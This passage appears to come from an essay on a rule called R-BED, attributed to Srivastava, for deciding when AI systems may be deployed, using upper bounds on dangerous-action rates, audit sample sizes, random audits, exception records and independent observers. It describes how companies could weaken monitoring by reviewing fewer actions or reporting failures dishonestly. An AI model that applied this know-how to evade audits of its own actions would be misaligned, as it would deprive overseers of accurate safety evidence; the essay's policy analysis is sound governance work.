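A company's incentive to review fewer actions depends on how the rule counts dangerous ones. Suppose 0.1% of the actions that a control allows are dangerous, and the company must act if its reviewers find any. Reviewing 3,000 random actions would find at least one 95% of the time, but reviewing 300 would do so only 26% of the time, so the company has an incentive to review fewer.

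R-BED reverses this incentive by using the upper bound on the rate. If the tolerable rate is 0.05%, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below 1%, so the claim is unresolved and the company can't deploy the system if the harm is severe. It would need about 6,000 clean reviews to show that the rate is tolerable. Srivastava also counts a route to harm that nobody monitors as unresolved, and reserves part of the monitoring budget for random audits. A provider that stopped collecting data would also breach its duty under Article 72 to monitor actively.

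Under the upper bound, a company would need about three million trials without a catastrophic failure to show that such failures occur in fewer than one in a million uses. Few tests are that large, so a strict rule would block nearly every system with a catastrophic failure mode, and companies would ask for exceptions. R-BED allows exceptions if someone records the reason, the approver and an expiry date, so the protection would depend on how often the approver refuses.

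All these replies assume that the company reports its own failures honestly. Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Observers the company doesn't control, such as the Austin school district with its bus cameras, remove much of the problem, because the company can't reduce what they see by monitoring its own system less.
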